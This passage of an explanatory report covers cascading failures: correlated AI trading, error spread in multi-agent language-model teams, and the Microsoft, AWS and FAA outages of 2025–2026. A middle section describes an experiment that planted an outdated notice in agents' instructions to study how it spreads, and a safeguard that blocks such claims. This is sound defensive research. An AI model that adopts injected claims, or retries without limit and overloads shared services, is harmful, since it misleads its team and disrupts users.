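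The seven models that Ross and colleagues tested give a rough idea of how similar such decisions could be, since the variances in their trading imply a correlation of about 0.5. Suppose that 100 funds each place an order with a standard deviation of 300 contracts, some buying and some selling. If the orders are independent, the typical imbalance between buying and selling is 3,000 contracts. If their correlation is ρ, it is

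300 × √(100 × (1 + 99ρ)).

At a correlation of 0.5, the typical imbalance is about 21,000 contracts, seven times as large as at zero correlation. In May 2010, the E-mini's fast traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. The typical imbalance in this example exceeds that at any correlation above about 0.03, so even a weak tendency to trade alike can matter when many funds share it.

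If several funds sold by volume, each program's sales would also raise the volume that the others respond to. With five resales per contract, one program that targets 9 percent of volume has a loop gain of 0.54. Two such programs have a combined gain of 1.08, so selling accelerates until the orders run out or something else stops it.

Real funds differ more than the ones in these examples. They have different clients, data, positions and rules, and an agent that manages pensions should not trade like one that manages a hedge fund. People also trade alike without a shared model, as they did in the crash of 1929. Shared false commentary misled language models together in Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, but nobody has shown a comparable effect in a real market.

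### What financial authorities say

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, described the same mechanism in a June consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It warned that dependence on a few providers and on shared models and data could push institutions toward correlated behavior and amplify herding in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The final version in October set out 12 practices for financial institutions, according to Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026). An earlier FSB report offered supervisors a range of indicators for tracking the use of AI in trading, lending and other areas, according to A-Team Insight's *FSB Guidance for Supervisors*. Supervisors need such indicators because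 they can't judge how many firms might trade alike without knowing which models the firms use.

So far, agents in finance appear to do work other than trading. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office tasks. The Asian Banker reports that JPMorgan planned in 2026 to deploy agents that could run on their own for hours, but that its chief analytics officer said longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

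The authorities' most prominent warnings in the summer of 2026 were about other dangers. In an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, wrote that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction and cautioned them about the risks of the most advanced AI. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) lists high share valuations, growing borrowing by small investors and weak cybersecurity as the reasons that the FSB and two North American regulators gave for concern. A fall in AI companies' share prices would not be a normal accident, but it could recreate the conditions of May 6, 2010, when a large sale came at a time when traders were nervous and there were few buyers.

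### Time to undo a trade

When a market closes, people have time to find and correct mistakes. The exchanges used the evening of May 6, 2010, to agree on which trades to cancel. Knight could have fixed its eighth server in the hour and a half before the opening, when the flood of orders began. If shares traded all night, mistakes could start doing damage when few staff are at work and few other traders are there to absorb a wrong order. In 2010 the E-mini already traded around the clock except for a 15-minute maintenance break each day. Longer hours also help stability, because investors can respond to news as it arrives instead of all at once at the opening.

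Settlement is the exchange of shares for money after a trade. For US shares, it took three business days in 2012 and has taken one since May 2024. The shorter delay leaves less time to cancel a mistaken trade before it settles.

The delay is also a risk, because a buyer or seller may fail before settlement. Slow settlement helped Knight's error grow, because the firm could buy billions of dollars' worth of shares within 45 minutes without paying for them that day. If every purchase had needed cash at once, the orders would have stopped when the cash ran out. Immediate settlement would have made individual mistakes harder to reverse but might have kept their total much smaller.

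### What automation adds on ordinary days

Fast traders provide a useful service most of the time. On the three days before the 2010 crash, about half of their trading came from offers they had posted and others had accepted. They supplied about a third of all such offers at the best available price, so a program was often available to trade with an investor who wanted to trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues write in their 2014 draft that the cost of providing this service in each market had fallen drastically, since a firm can use the same technology in many markets with little change. In its order against Knight, the SEC also credits automation with faster trading and some lower costs for investors.

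Small savings add up when trading volume is high. Aldrich and colleagues put E-mini trading in this period at often more than $200 billion a day. Saving one-thousandth of a percent on $200 billion comes to $2 million a day, or about $500 million over a year of 250 trading days, slightly more than Knight lost. Investors don't keep the whole benefit, because fast traders also profit from reaching good prices ahead of slower ones.

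The extra liquidity is least dependable in a crisis. High-frequency traders kept trading on May 6, with 29 percent of E-mini trading compared with 34 percent on the three earlier days, but they were unwilling to hold much more than usual. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another such crash depended on the ratio of fast traders taking up offers to slower investors who trade on what they think an asset is worth. Everyday trading costs in a market can therefore fall while the market becomes more likely to run out of buyers in a crisis.

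## How errors grow when language-model agents pass work to one another

Unlike pricing and trading programs, which affect one another through numbers, language-model agents that share a job do so through text. That text can carry any kind of mistake, from a wrong date to a misunderstood instruction. How far a mistake spreads depends partly on which agents read whose work.

### Ways to arrange a team

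Suppose a company uses a team of agents to decide whether to rent a warehouse. The listing gives the floor area as 12,000 square feet, but one agent records it as 12,000 square meters, almost eleven times as large.

In the simplest arrangement, several agents work independently and a program merges their results. If one agent gets the area wrong, the other agents aren't misled, because they never see its result. But nothing compares the results, so the wrong area goes into the final report, possibly along with the right one.

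A central coordinator gives each agent part of the job and reads the results. It may notice that the rent per square meter looks far too low and send the work back. If it misses the mistake, it may repeat the wrong area in its next instructions to every agent.

In a peer debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. If two agents calculate an area correctly and a third gets it wrong, the two may lead the third to correct itself, or they may adopt its wrong figure.

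In a chain, each agent works on the previous one's output. For example, one agent extracts a warehouse's floor area, a second calculates how many pallets will fit, and a third recommends signing the lease. If the floor area is wrong, the third agent can't find the mistake without redoing the earlier work, because it receives only the number of pallets.

MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, lists 14 failure modes drawn from records of multi-agent runs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) gives its three main groups as specification issues, misalignment between agents, and verification failures. At the warehouse company, these could be an instruction that doesn't specify units, an agent that passes on the number without its units, and a checker that looks only at the report's formatting.

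### The arithmetic of ten agents

Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, and the result is wrong if any part is wrong. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of making an error, independently of the others, the chance that the job fails is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 8 times the rate for one agent doing one part. Now add a checker that catches and corrects three quarters of the errors before anyone uses the work. Each part is then wrong 1.25 percent of the time, and the job fails with probability

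1 − 0.9875¹⁰ ≈ 0.12.

Real models' errors are correlated, so the independence assumption does not hold. Errors tend to cluster in the same jobs, so fewer jobs fail than if errors were independent, but a checker that shares the agents' mistakes also catches fewer of them.

The eightfold increase comes from the number of parts. A single agent doing all ten parts, with the same 5 percent chance of error on each, would also fail 40 percent of the time. Error amplification compares a team with a single agent on the same task, so in this example it is 1.

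Dividing a job among agents makes failure more likely if information gets lost between them. Suppose ten agents work in sequence, each with a 5 percent chance of error, and each of the nine handovers has a 1 percent chance of garbling something. If any one error spoils the result, the team fails 45 percent of the time. If each agent does its smaller part more reliably, with a 3 percent error rate, the team fails 33 percent of the time. Agents can also duplicate work. If three agents do the same part and the majority answer wins, independent error rates of 5 percent lead to a wrong answer only 0.7 percent of the time.

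Agents in a chain may also correct what they inherit. Suppose each agent fixes half of the errors it receives and has a 5 percent chance of introducing one. The error rate p then levels off where

p = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × p,

which gives about 9.5 percent however long the chain is. If no agent corrected anything, the rate would climb toward 100 percent.

### What the figure of 17.2 measures

A widely quoted figure for error amplification comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (a different group from the Kim and colleagues who measured correlated errors). They posted *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* in December 2025 and later revised it. They compared single agents with four kinds of team: independent, centrally coordinated, debating, and a hybrid that adds direct messages between agents to central coordination. Most teams had three working agents. They tested 260 configurations, using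 nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, and tried to give teams and single agents equal computing budgets.

The revised text defines two kinds of error amplification. The task-level factor is the share of tasks that a team fails divided by the share that a single agent fails. The trace-level factor estimates how much extra computation coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the agents' logs. The table shows the trace-level factors that Kim and colleagues report, next to failure ratios calculated from their average success rates.

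| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

People often misquote 17.2 as a failure rate. It can't be a ratio of failure rates either, because single agents failed 53 percent of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only about 1.9. The paper puts the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than most of the ratios in the table. Its introduction encourages this misreading by describing the 17.2 as mistakes that cascade to the final output.

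The study also found that teams with a coordinator or a debate made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6 percent more. Central coordination therefore reduced factual errors even though it multiplied trace-level errors by 4.4. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the trace-level factor did not significantly predict success on its own. They think coordination overhead better explains the differences between teams.

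Coordination helped most with omissions, in which an agent leaves out something the team has already established. Omission rates were about 16 to 25 percent for single agents and 8.3 percent for centrally coordinated teams. Hybrid teams had more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4 percent compared with 1.8 percent under central coordination alone. The additional messages gave agents more chances to correct one another but also created more ways to fail, as Perrow would have expected.

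### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

Teams of agents had average success rates from 70.0 percent lower to 80.8 percent higher than a single agent's, depending on the task and how the team was arranged. The largest gain came from central coordination on Finance Agent, a benchmark of questions for financial analysts, where success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. This work is easy to divide because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations.

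The largest loss came from independent teams on PlanCraft, in which agents make objects in Minecraft. The single agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time and the independent team 17.0 percent, so the team failed 1.9 times as often. On Finance Agent, the coordinated team failed 0.57 times as often as the single agent.

Making an object in PlanCraft takes a fixed sequence of steps. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made a wall in three turns. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The losses on PlanCraft reflect this wasted effort as well as errors that spread. Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3 percent).

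Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict success. It explained about 37 percent of the variation among configurations it had not seen (cross-validated R-squared of 0.373). A simpler formula that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so measuring coordination and error amplification added little. The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations, but it did worse on three newer models. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but central coordination or debate did better each time.

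### How a false claim spreads

A study from March 2026, Xie, Zhu and colleagues' *From Spark to Fire*, models a false claim as something that agents catch from one another. For each agent i, s_i(t) is the probability that it relies on the claim in round t. An agent that relies on the claim drops it with probability δ each round. A message from such an agent leads a reader to adopt the claim with probability β. The probability for the next round is then

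s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βs_j(t))],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one message has this effect. While few agents rely on the claim, it spreads if

βρ > δ,

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. This is the same kind of test as the one for sellers who follow one another's prices.

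If every agent reads every other, ρ is the number of agents minus one. For groups of this kind, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With five agents, the claim would initially spread by a factor of

1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 4 ≈ 2.5

each round. To stop the growth without changing δ, the team's designers would have to reduce β to about 0.6 percent. The test is less useful for a one-way chain. A chain has no loops, so ρ is zero, but a false claim can still travel from the first agent to the last.

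The experimenters built teams of agents with six popular software packages. They planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved in the standing instructions of each team's first agent. They identified three weaknesses.

The first is cascade amplification, in which a small error spreads through the team. With five of the six packages, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with agents assigned to review the work.

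The second weakness is that the damage depends on where the error starts. In two packages with a central coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7 percent of the team in one package and 15.9 percent in the other. The coordinators mostly kept workers' errors from spreading, but nothing stopped the coordinators' own errors.

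The third weakness, which Xie and colleagues call consensus inertia, is that a late correction conflicts with all the work already built on the error. A correction at step 2 came after one round's worth of contaminated output, compared with 3.9 rounds' worth for a correction at step 6. These figures indicate how much work the team may have to redo, but not how often it would reject the correction.

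The experiment probably overstates how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because the notice was planted in the agents' standing instructions, which developers train agents to follow. A plain false claim in an ordinary message rarely affected the final product, although it did in 47 percent of runs in one setting. But companies do leave outdated information in agents' instructions, and the planted notice imitates that reasonably well.

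### Detecting errors and blocking them

Xie and colleagues also built a safeguard that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts the record, the safeguard sends it back for correction. Depending on the setting, it either verifies uncertain claims or passes them on with a warning.

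In tests with planted claims, some worded to sound authoritative, the fastest setting kept the error out of the final product in 89 percent of runs on average. The strictest setting raised this to 94 percent. When agents only reviewed their own work, the figure was 32 percent. Some results were weaker than these averages, including 58 percent for the fastest setting in one group of tests.

For each usable, error-free result, the fastest setting needed about two thirds more text and time than self-review. The strictest setting needed 4.5 times as much text and more than twice the time.

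Most of the protection came from blocking. When the experimenters left detection on but turned off blocking and correction, only 3 percent of runs avoided the error, about the same as with no safeguard. In the ten-agent example, the checker likewise lowers the failure rate only because someone corrects the errors it catches.

### Mentioning an error without adopting it

Researchers can mistake a warning about an error for the error itself. Rodrigues (2026) withdrew one of his claims for this reason in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. In his experiments, three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. He had reported that the rate of false statements rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when all the agents saw one another's work, and had concluded that the error was spreading through the team.

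But the language model that judged the outputs may have flagged any statement at odds with the facts. By that standard, the sentence "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" would count as an error, even though it is a correct warning.

Rodrigues no longer had the original outputs, so he rescored outputs from a later version of the experiment, in which the rate had risen from 0.289 to 0.554. He had three models count only the false statements that agents presented as their own claims. By this count, sharing work lowered the rate by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave the correct destination.

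No person has checked these labels yet, and some further runs showed a small increase in errors. The instructions also told agents to point out discrepancies, which many real instructions don't do.

These results may differ from those of Xie and colleagues because only some of the agents could check what they were told. The trip planners had the correct destination in their own task, but the agents that received the notice about the data source probably had nothing to compare it with.

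*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that one kind of error shrank while another grew in the same set of runs. The study used chains of three agents, each of which saw the original question and all the earlier answers. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, an amplification factor of 0.64. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so inaccuracy rose by about 9 percent. Later agents may have removed some correct details along with the unsupported claims.

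### Predicting the spread from each agent's behavior

If errors spread from agent to agent, measuring each agent separately should make it possible to predict what the whole team will do. Yu, Lu and colleagues tried this in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (November 2026), using a method called REPA. They ran a team of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. An observer model scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs, with separate scores for four kinds of error, such as false facts and irrelevant material.

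From many such pairs, REPA estimates two matrices for each agent. One describes how errors in the incoming messages combine in the agent's input, and the other describes how the agent turns errors in its input into errors in its output. REPA then multiplies the effects along each path from the original error to the final answer and adds the products.

Suppose, for example, that a researcher passes on 80 percent of an error to two analysts. Each analyst passes on half of what it receives to an editor, who keeps 90 percent of that. Each path then carries

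0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

of the original error, and the two together carry 0.72. If one analyst checks the source and passes on only a tenth, the total falls to 0.43. These numbers describe how much of the error's content survives, and are not probabilities that the final answer is wrong.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require facts from several documents. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly errors spread and compared REPA's predicted ranking with the measured one. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Direct regression, which predicts the final error straight from the original one, reached 0.47.

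REPA predicted the size of errors only slightly better than direct regression. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression.

The comparison also favored REPA because it treated cases where every agent received the planted error separately from cases where only one did, while direct regression used one formula for both. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when all agents received the error, but by about 2 to 4 points when one did. Some of REPA's advantage may therefore come from using information about who received the error. The observer model's input also included a description of the planted error, which may have influenced its scores despite instructions not to treat it as evidence.

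REPA can also help find the source of a fault. When the experimenters disabled one agent, REPA identified it 77 percent of the time. Comparing only how much each agent's own behavior had changed identified it 43 percent of the time, because later agents also behave differently when they receive bad input. But REPA needs a normal run on the same question for comparison, which the operator of a live system may not have.

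Tracking the risk of error over several steps does not always make wrong outputs much easier to detect. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that estimates each agent's risk of error from the risks of the agents whose work it uses. In sequential systems, tracking risk over several steps raised the method's AUROC by 0.03. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong output than to a randomly chosen correct one.

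### Whether stronger models reduce amplification

A stronger model can make a team of agents much more reliable without reducing the ratio between the team's error rate and a single agent's. In the ten-agent example, cutting each agent's error rate from 5 to 1 percent lowers the team's from 40 to 9.6 percent, but the ratio rises from 8 to almost 10.

In the experiments, stronger models were not clearly better at resisting other agents' errors. Without planted errors, the largest of the three models that Yu and colleagues tested was the most accurate in every arrangement, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy when every agent received false information. Part of this loss may reflect the model's higher starting point, since a model that gets few answers right has less accuracy to lose.

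Kim and colleagues used a web research benchmark to test three newer models that had the same score for general ability. With GPT-5.2, independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent. The ratio was 0.94 with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 0.97 with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

Stronger models may help more by making teams of agents unnecessary. Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that adding agents helps less when a single agent already does well. When the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, adding others tended to make results worse. A company that gives the whole job to one good agent avoids handovers, although that agent's mistakes can still build up over a long task.

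### From benchmarks to deployed systems

The general patterns in these experiments are more likely than the exact numbers to carry over to deployed systems. An error that every agent receives should do more damage than one that reaches a single agent, and a coordinator's mistake should spread further than a worker's. The size of these differences depends on the models, the instructions and the task.

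The samples are also small. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each of two benchmarks, so individual results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points. Yu and colleagues tested three models from one family, Qwen, in six fixed arrangements. None of these studies used the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found only two that were mainly about coordination between agents. They also warn that benchmark scores can mislead when test questions leak into training data or weak tests accept wrong solutions.

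Deployed agents may work on a job for days and build on files that other agents wrote weeks earlier, so an error has more chances to spread than in a short benchmark task. Deployed agents can also act on an error. For example, an agent could sign a lease based on the wrong warehouse area, an error that would only count as a failed question in a benchmark.

Companies can, however, use safeguards that many of these experiments lacked. They can check the floor area against the landlord's plans, run automated tests on code, and change an arrangement that keeps failing. None of these studies measured how often errors spread in companies' working systems. A company can estimate task-level amplification for its own work by giving the same sample of jobs to a single agent and to a team, and counting how many each gets wrong.

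## How automatic recovery can spread a failure

Large online services run on many thousands of computers, some of which are always broken. Programs deal with most of these faults before anyone notices, mainly through failover, which moves work from a failing part to a spare one, and retries, which repeat requests that got no answer. Both work well when faults are small and independent, but they can spread a failure and prolong it when many machines are short of capacity at once or share a defect.

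### Failover and retries

Suppose ten servers run a website, each at 80 percent of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine take over its work and run at 89 percent. If a second fails, the remaining eight run at 100 percent. If a third fails, the remaining seven would have to run at 114 percent, so they slow down or crash, and every crash leaves more work for the rest.

Spare capacity helps less when the requests themselves cause the failure. If one kind of request crashes a server, failover sends the next such request to a healthy server, which crashes too.

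Retries are very effective against random faults. If 1 percent of attempts fail independently and a program makes up to three retries, all four attempts fail for only one request in 100 million. The extra attempts add about 1 percent to the load. In general, if each attempt fails with probability p, the average number of attempts per request is

1 + p + p² + p³.

This comes to about 1.9 when half of all attempts fail and 4 when all fail. A complete failure can therefore quadruple the load on the service while it is recovering.

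Retries at several levels multiply. Suppose a phone app calls a web server, the web server calls a payment service, and the payment service calls a database. If each of the three callers tries each request up to four times, one tap on the phone can cause 4³ = 64 requests to the database.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes outages that continue after the original fault has gone. In a metastable failure, an event triggers an overload, and a feedback loop then keeps the system overloaded.

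For example, suppose a server can process 1,000 requests a second and receives 700 new ones. Callers give up after one second and retry up to three times. A fault stops the server for ten seconds, and a queue builds up. When the server resumes, it starts with the oldest requests, whose callers have already given up and sent new copies, so its answers arrive too late to be of use. Each new request now turns into four attempts, so the server receives 2,800 attempts a second and the queue keeps growing even though the fault is over.

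Reducing demand alone would break this loop only if new requests fell below 250 a second, because four times 250 is 1,000. Bronson and colleagues call a system vulnerable when it is running normally but a trigger could push it into lasting overload. This server is vulnerable at any load between 250 and 1,000 requests a second. A company could avoid the danger by staying below 250, but that would leave three quarters of its capacity idle. Bronson and colleagues observed that many companies choose to run in the vulnerable range because it is more efficient.

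The loop depends on wasted work as well as on retries. If the server discarded requests whose callers had given up, it could answer up to 1,000 live requests a second, and the backlog would clear.

Metastable failures are a recurring cause of severe outages. A follow-up study, *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), found 22 of them at 11 organizations. Metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over about a decade.

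### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, was largely unusable for almost 24 hours on November 12 and 13, 2026. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden defect in Windows that affected only the configuration used on Exchange Online's gateways, the servers that receive users' requests.

A July fix for the gateway software introduced the defect. The defect caused lock contention, according to the preliminary report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). A lock lets only one part of a program use shared data at a time, while the others wait. More parts can be waiting at once on a machine with more processor cores, so the defect was worse on newer, more powerful servers.

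Microsoft had tested the fix under heavy load, but mostly on machines with fewer cores. This was reasonable, because older and weaker machines usually fail first. Microsoft also tries changes on small parts of its network before installing them everywhere, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). As at Knight Capital, installing in stages did not reveal the fault, and the fix ran worldwide for more than three months without causing problems.

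Three conditions then coincided. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's servers were out of service, so each of the others had about 16 percent more work. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing servers to an unrelated issue, while its final report attributed them to planned maintenance. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, had moved onto the same gateway the evening before. North American traffic reached its daily peak on Thursday morning.

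Some accounts date the start of the outage to November 11 because of the Teams failover, but users lost service on November 12. The table combines times from EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026), The Straits Times and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

| Eastern time | UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Nov. 11, 8:07 p.m. | Nov. 12, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the email gateway |
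| Nov. 12, 11:20 a.m. | Nov. 12, 16:20 | Users start to lose service |
| Nov. 13, about 2:30 a.m. | Nov. 13, about 07:30 | Microsoft starts to install a repair |
| Nov. 13, 11:10 a.m. | Nov. 13, 16:10 | Main disruption ends |
| Nov. 13, 11:15 p.m. | Nov. 14, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The 15-hour figure in many reports refers to two other periods. About 15 hours passed between the Teams failover and the outage, and about 15 more passed before Microsoft began installing the repair.

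### How the failure spread

Under the heavier load, the defect exhausted the servers' processors and memory, and they stopped responding. Automatic traffic management sent their requests to working servers, which had the same defect and now had more to do. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) quotes a post by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, who said the failure crossed the whole fleet "in less than two hours." At worst, more than 80 percent of the gateway servers were unresponsive. If all the original traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each of those servers would have received five times its usual share.

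Microsoft runs two separate gateways to keep problems in one from spreading to the other. Failover weakened this separation when it put Teams and email on the same gateway. Teams recovered by moving back to the other gateway, along with the file services OneDrive and SharePoint, but the email service, Exchange Online, had too much traffic to follow. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists the failed containment system as a separate cause, alongside the defect and the reduced capacity.

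The usual repairs failed as well. Engineers rolled back recent updates, but this did not help because the defect was months old. Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for a failure of so many servers at once. Servers that came back online received a backlog of traffic and failed again. During the outage, the company said in a status message that its actions so far "have not provided the anticipated relief" (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *Microsoft Outage*).

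Engineers eventually wrote an update that restored the pre-July code. They took groups of servers out of service, often more than half of a region at a time, then updated and restarted them before letting traffic return. This took little capacity from the overloaded service, because its servers were crashing as soon as they received traffic.

The repeated crashes resemble a metastable failure, but the defect was still present and could have brought the servers down again without any backlog. The case would be clearer if the servers had kept failing after the update, which Microsoft's staged restart was meant to prevent.

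### Effects outside Microsoft

Within about an hour, users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems to the monitoring site Downdetector. The outage disrupted government computer systems in Japan and affected hospitals, schools and police departments elsewhere. Many organizations fell back on phone calls and paper. Some system administrators could not open Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing an organization's devices, which they might have needed to respond to the outage. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), no email was lost, though much of it arrived late.

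Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that the outage blocked warnings about chlorine at a theme park hotel in Germany, and 15 guests were injured. An office software outage does not release chlorine, so something else must have gone wrong at the hotel too. Either problem alone might have injured no one. Microsoft's engineers could hardly have known that a chlorine alarm depended on their gateway, and the hotel's managers may not have known either.

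### Whether it was a normal accident

The defect explains only why the first servers stopped. The failure spread to the rest because failover kept sending traffic to machines with the same defect, and it lasted into the next day because neither rollback nor automated recovery worked. If these problems are counted as failures too, several failures interacted, as Perrow's definition of a normal accident requires. Microsoft counts only the defect as a failure and says the three other conditions would have been harmless without it, even in combination. By that count, the outage would be a component failure accident.

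The definition also requires that nobody foresaw the interaction. Engineers have known for years that overload can spread from server to server, and Bronson and colleagues had published on lasting overload five years before the outage. Microsoft apparently did not expect overload to reach the whole fleet, since its recovery tools could not handle it when it did. The outage therefore meets Perrow's definition if we consider the particular path the failure took, but this is doubtful if we consider the general type of failure.

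It gives less support to his claim that such accidents are unavoidable. Load-testing the newest servers with a realistic mix of traffic might have exposed the defect in July, and limiting how much traffic failover could move might have kept the failure to one region. Companies also have some interest in describing an outage as a rare coincidence, because that makes them look unlucky rather than careless.

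Microsoft says that AI did not cause the outage, and the July fix came before that fall's patching rush. The case is still relevant to AI because AI products run on the affected infrastructure. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, also went down. Any agent that depended on Exchange Online to read or send email would have lost access too, however reliable its model was.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

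Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) explains how two automated processes at AWS interfered with each other on the night of October 19, 2025. DynamoDB is a database service used by customers and by many of Amazon's other services. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of computers.

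One Amazon program regularly drew up plans for which addresses the name should point to. Three copies of a second program, called Enactors, carried out the plans. Amazon ran them in separate locations so that the service could survive the loss of one.

That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, the check was out of date. A second Enactor had meanwhile applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and the second Enactor's cleanup then deleted the old plan, which was now in use. The deletion left the database's name with no addresses and blocked further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

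Each process did what Amazon had built it to do, and the conflict was possible only because there was more than one Enactor. This illustrates Perrow's objection to redundancy. It does not show that a single Enactor would have been safer overall, since Amazon's account does not include how many outages the spare Enactors had prevented.

The database recovered in less than three hours, but problems continued in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program keeps a lease on each physical machine and has to renew it regularly. Many leases had expired during the database outage. When the database returned at about 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, the program tried to renew them all, but the work took so long that leases expired again before it finished. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse." Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that ran the program,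 and it had recovered all the leases by 5:28 a.m. This is a clearer metastable failure than Microsoft's because the overload sustained itself for about three hours after the original fault was gone.

A third problem came from health checks, which test whether a machine works and take it out of service if it doesn't. Some new servers failed the checks because their network settings had not yet reached them. They then alternated between passing and failing, which moved them in and out of service. This put more strain on the checking system and removed capacity that customers needed. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off automatic failover for these checks, which returned the healthy capacity to service.

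The outage may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. Amazon switched off both address programs worldwide until it could correct them.

### The flight stoppage of November 13, 2026

The day after Microsoft's outage began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures at all US airports for about five hours. It first reported only communication problems at several of the centers that control traffic between airports. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

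VandeHei and Allen report that a network problem overwhelmed older equipment and set off a cascade. As of November 18, the government attributed the failure to the replacement of copper wires with fiber, which is compatible with their report. Neither account involves AI or an attack.

The FAA contained the failure by stopping departures, a simple measure that was unavailable to Microsoft. Because aircraft can wait at a gate for hours, the FAA could keep new flights out of a system that could not safely handle them. The stop disrupted thousands of flights, but delay is much better than a collision. Nationwide stops are very rare, and *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S.* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) lists only two earlier ones, in September 2001 and January 2023.

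### How AI agents could add to an overload

AI agents can add another layer of retries. An agent that gets an error from a tool may call the tool again, even though the underlying software may already have retried several times. If an agent makes five attempts on top of the three layers described earlier, one task can send 5 × 64 = 320 requests to the database. A person who sees the same error several times may give up, while a thousand agents can keep retrying all night. However, an agent can also read a message asking users to come back in an hour and schedule its next attempt accordingly, which a simple retry program may not do.

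Failover between AI providers could also move an overload from one to another. Suppose provider A handles 60 percent of all requests to language models, and provider B handles the other 40 percent while running at 70 percent of its capacity. If A fails and half of its requests go to B as the backup, B's load rises by three quarters, to about 123 percent of capacity. Each customer's backup plan would work if only that customer needed it. But if B cannot refuse some of the new requests, its own customers may lose service too.

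These are calculations with invented numbers. None of the three outages above is known to have grown in either way.

### Outages attributed to AI agents

Microsoft's traffic management and Amazon's Enactors are ordinary automation, which follows rules engineers wrote in advance. The outages that reports blame on an AI agent were much smaller.

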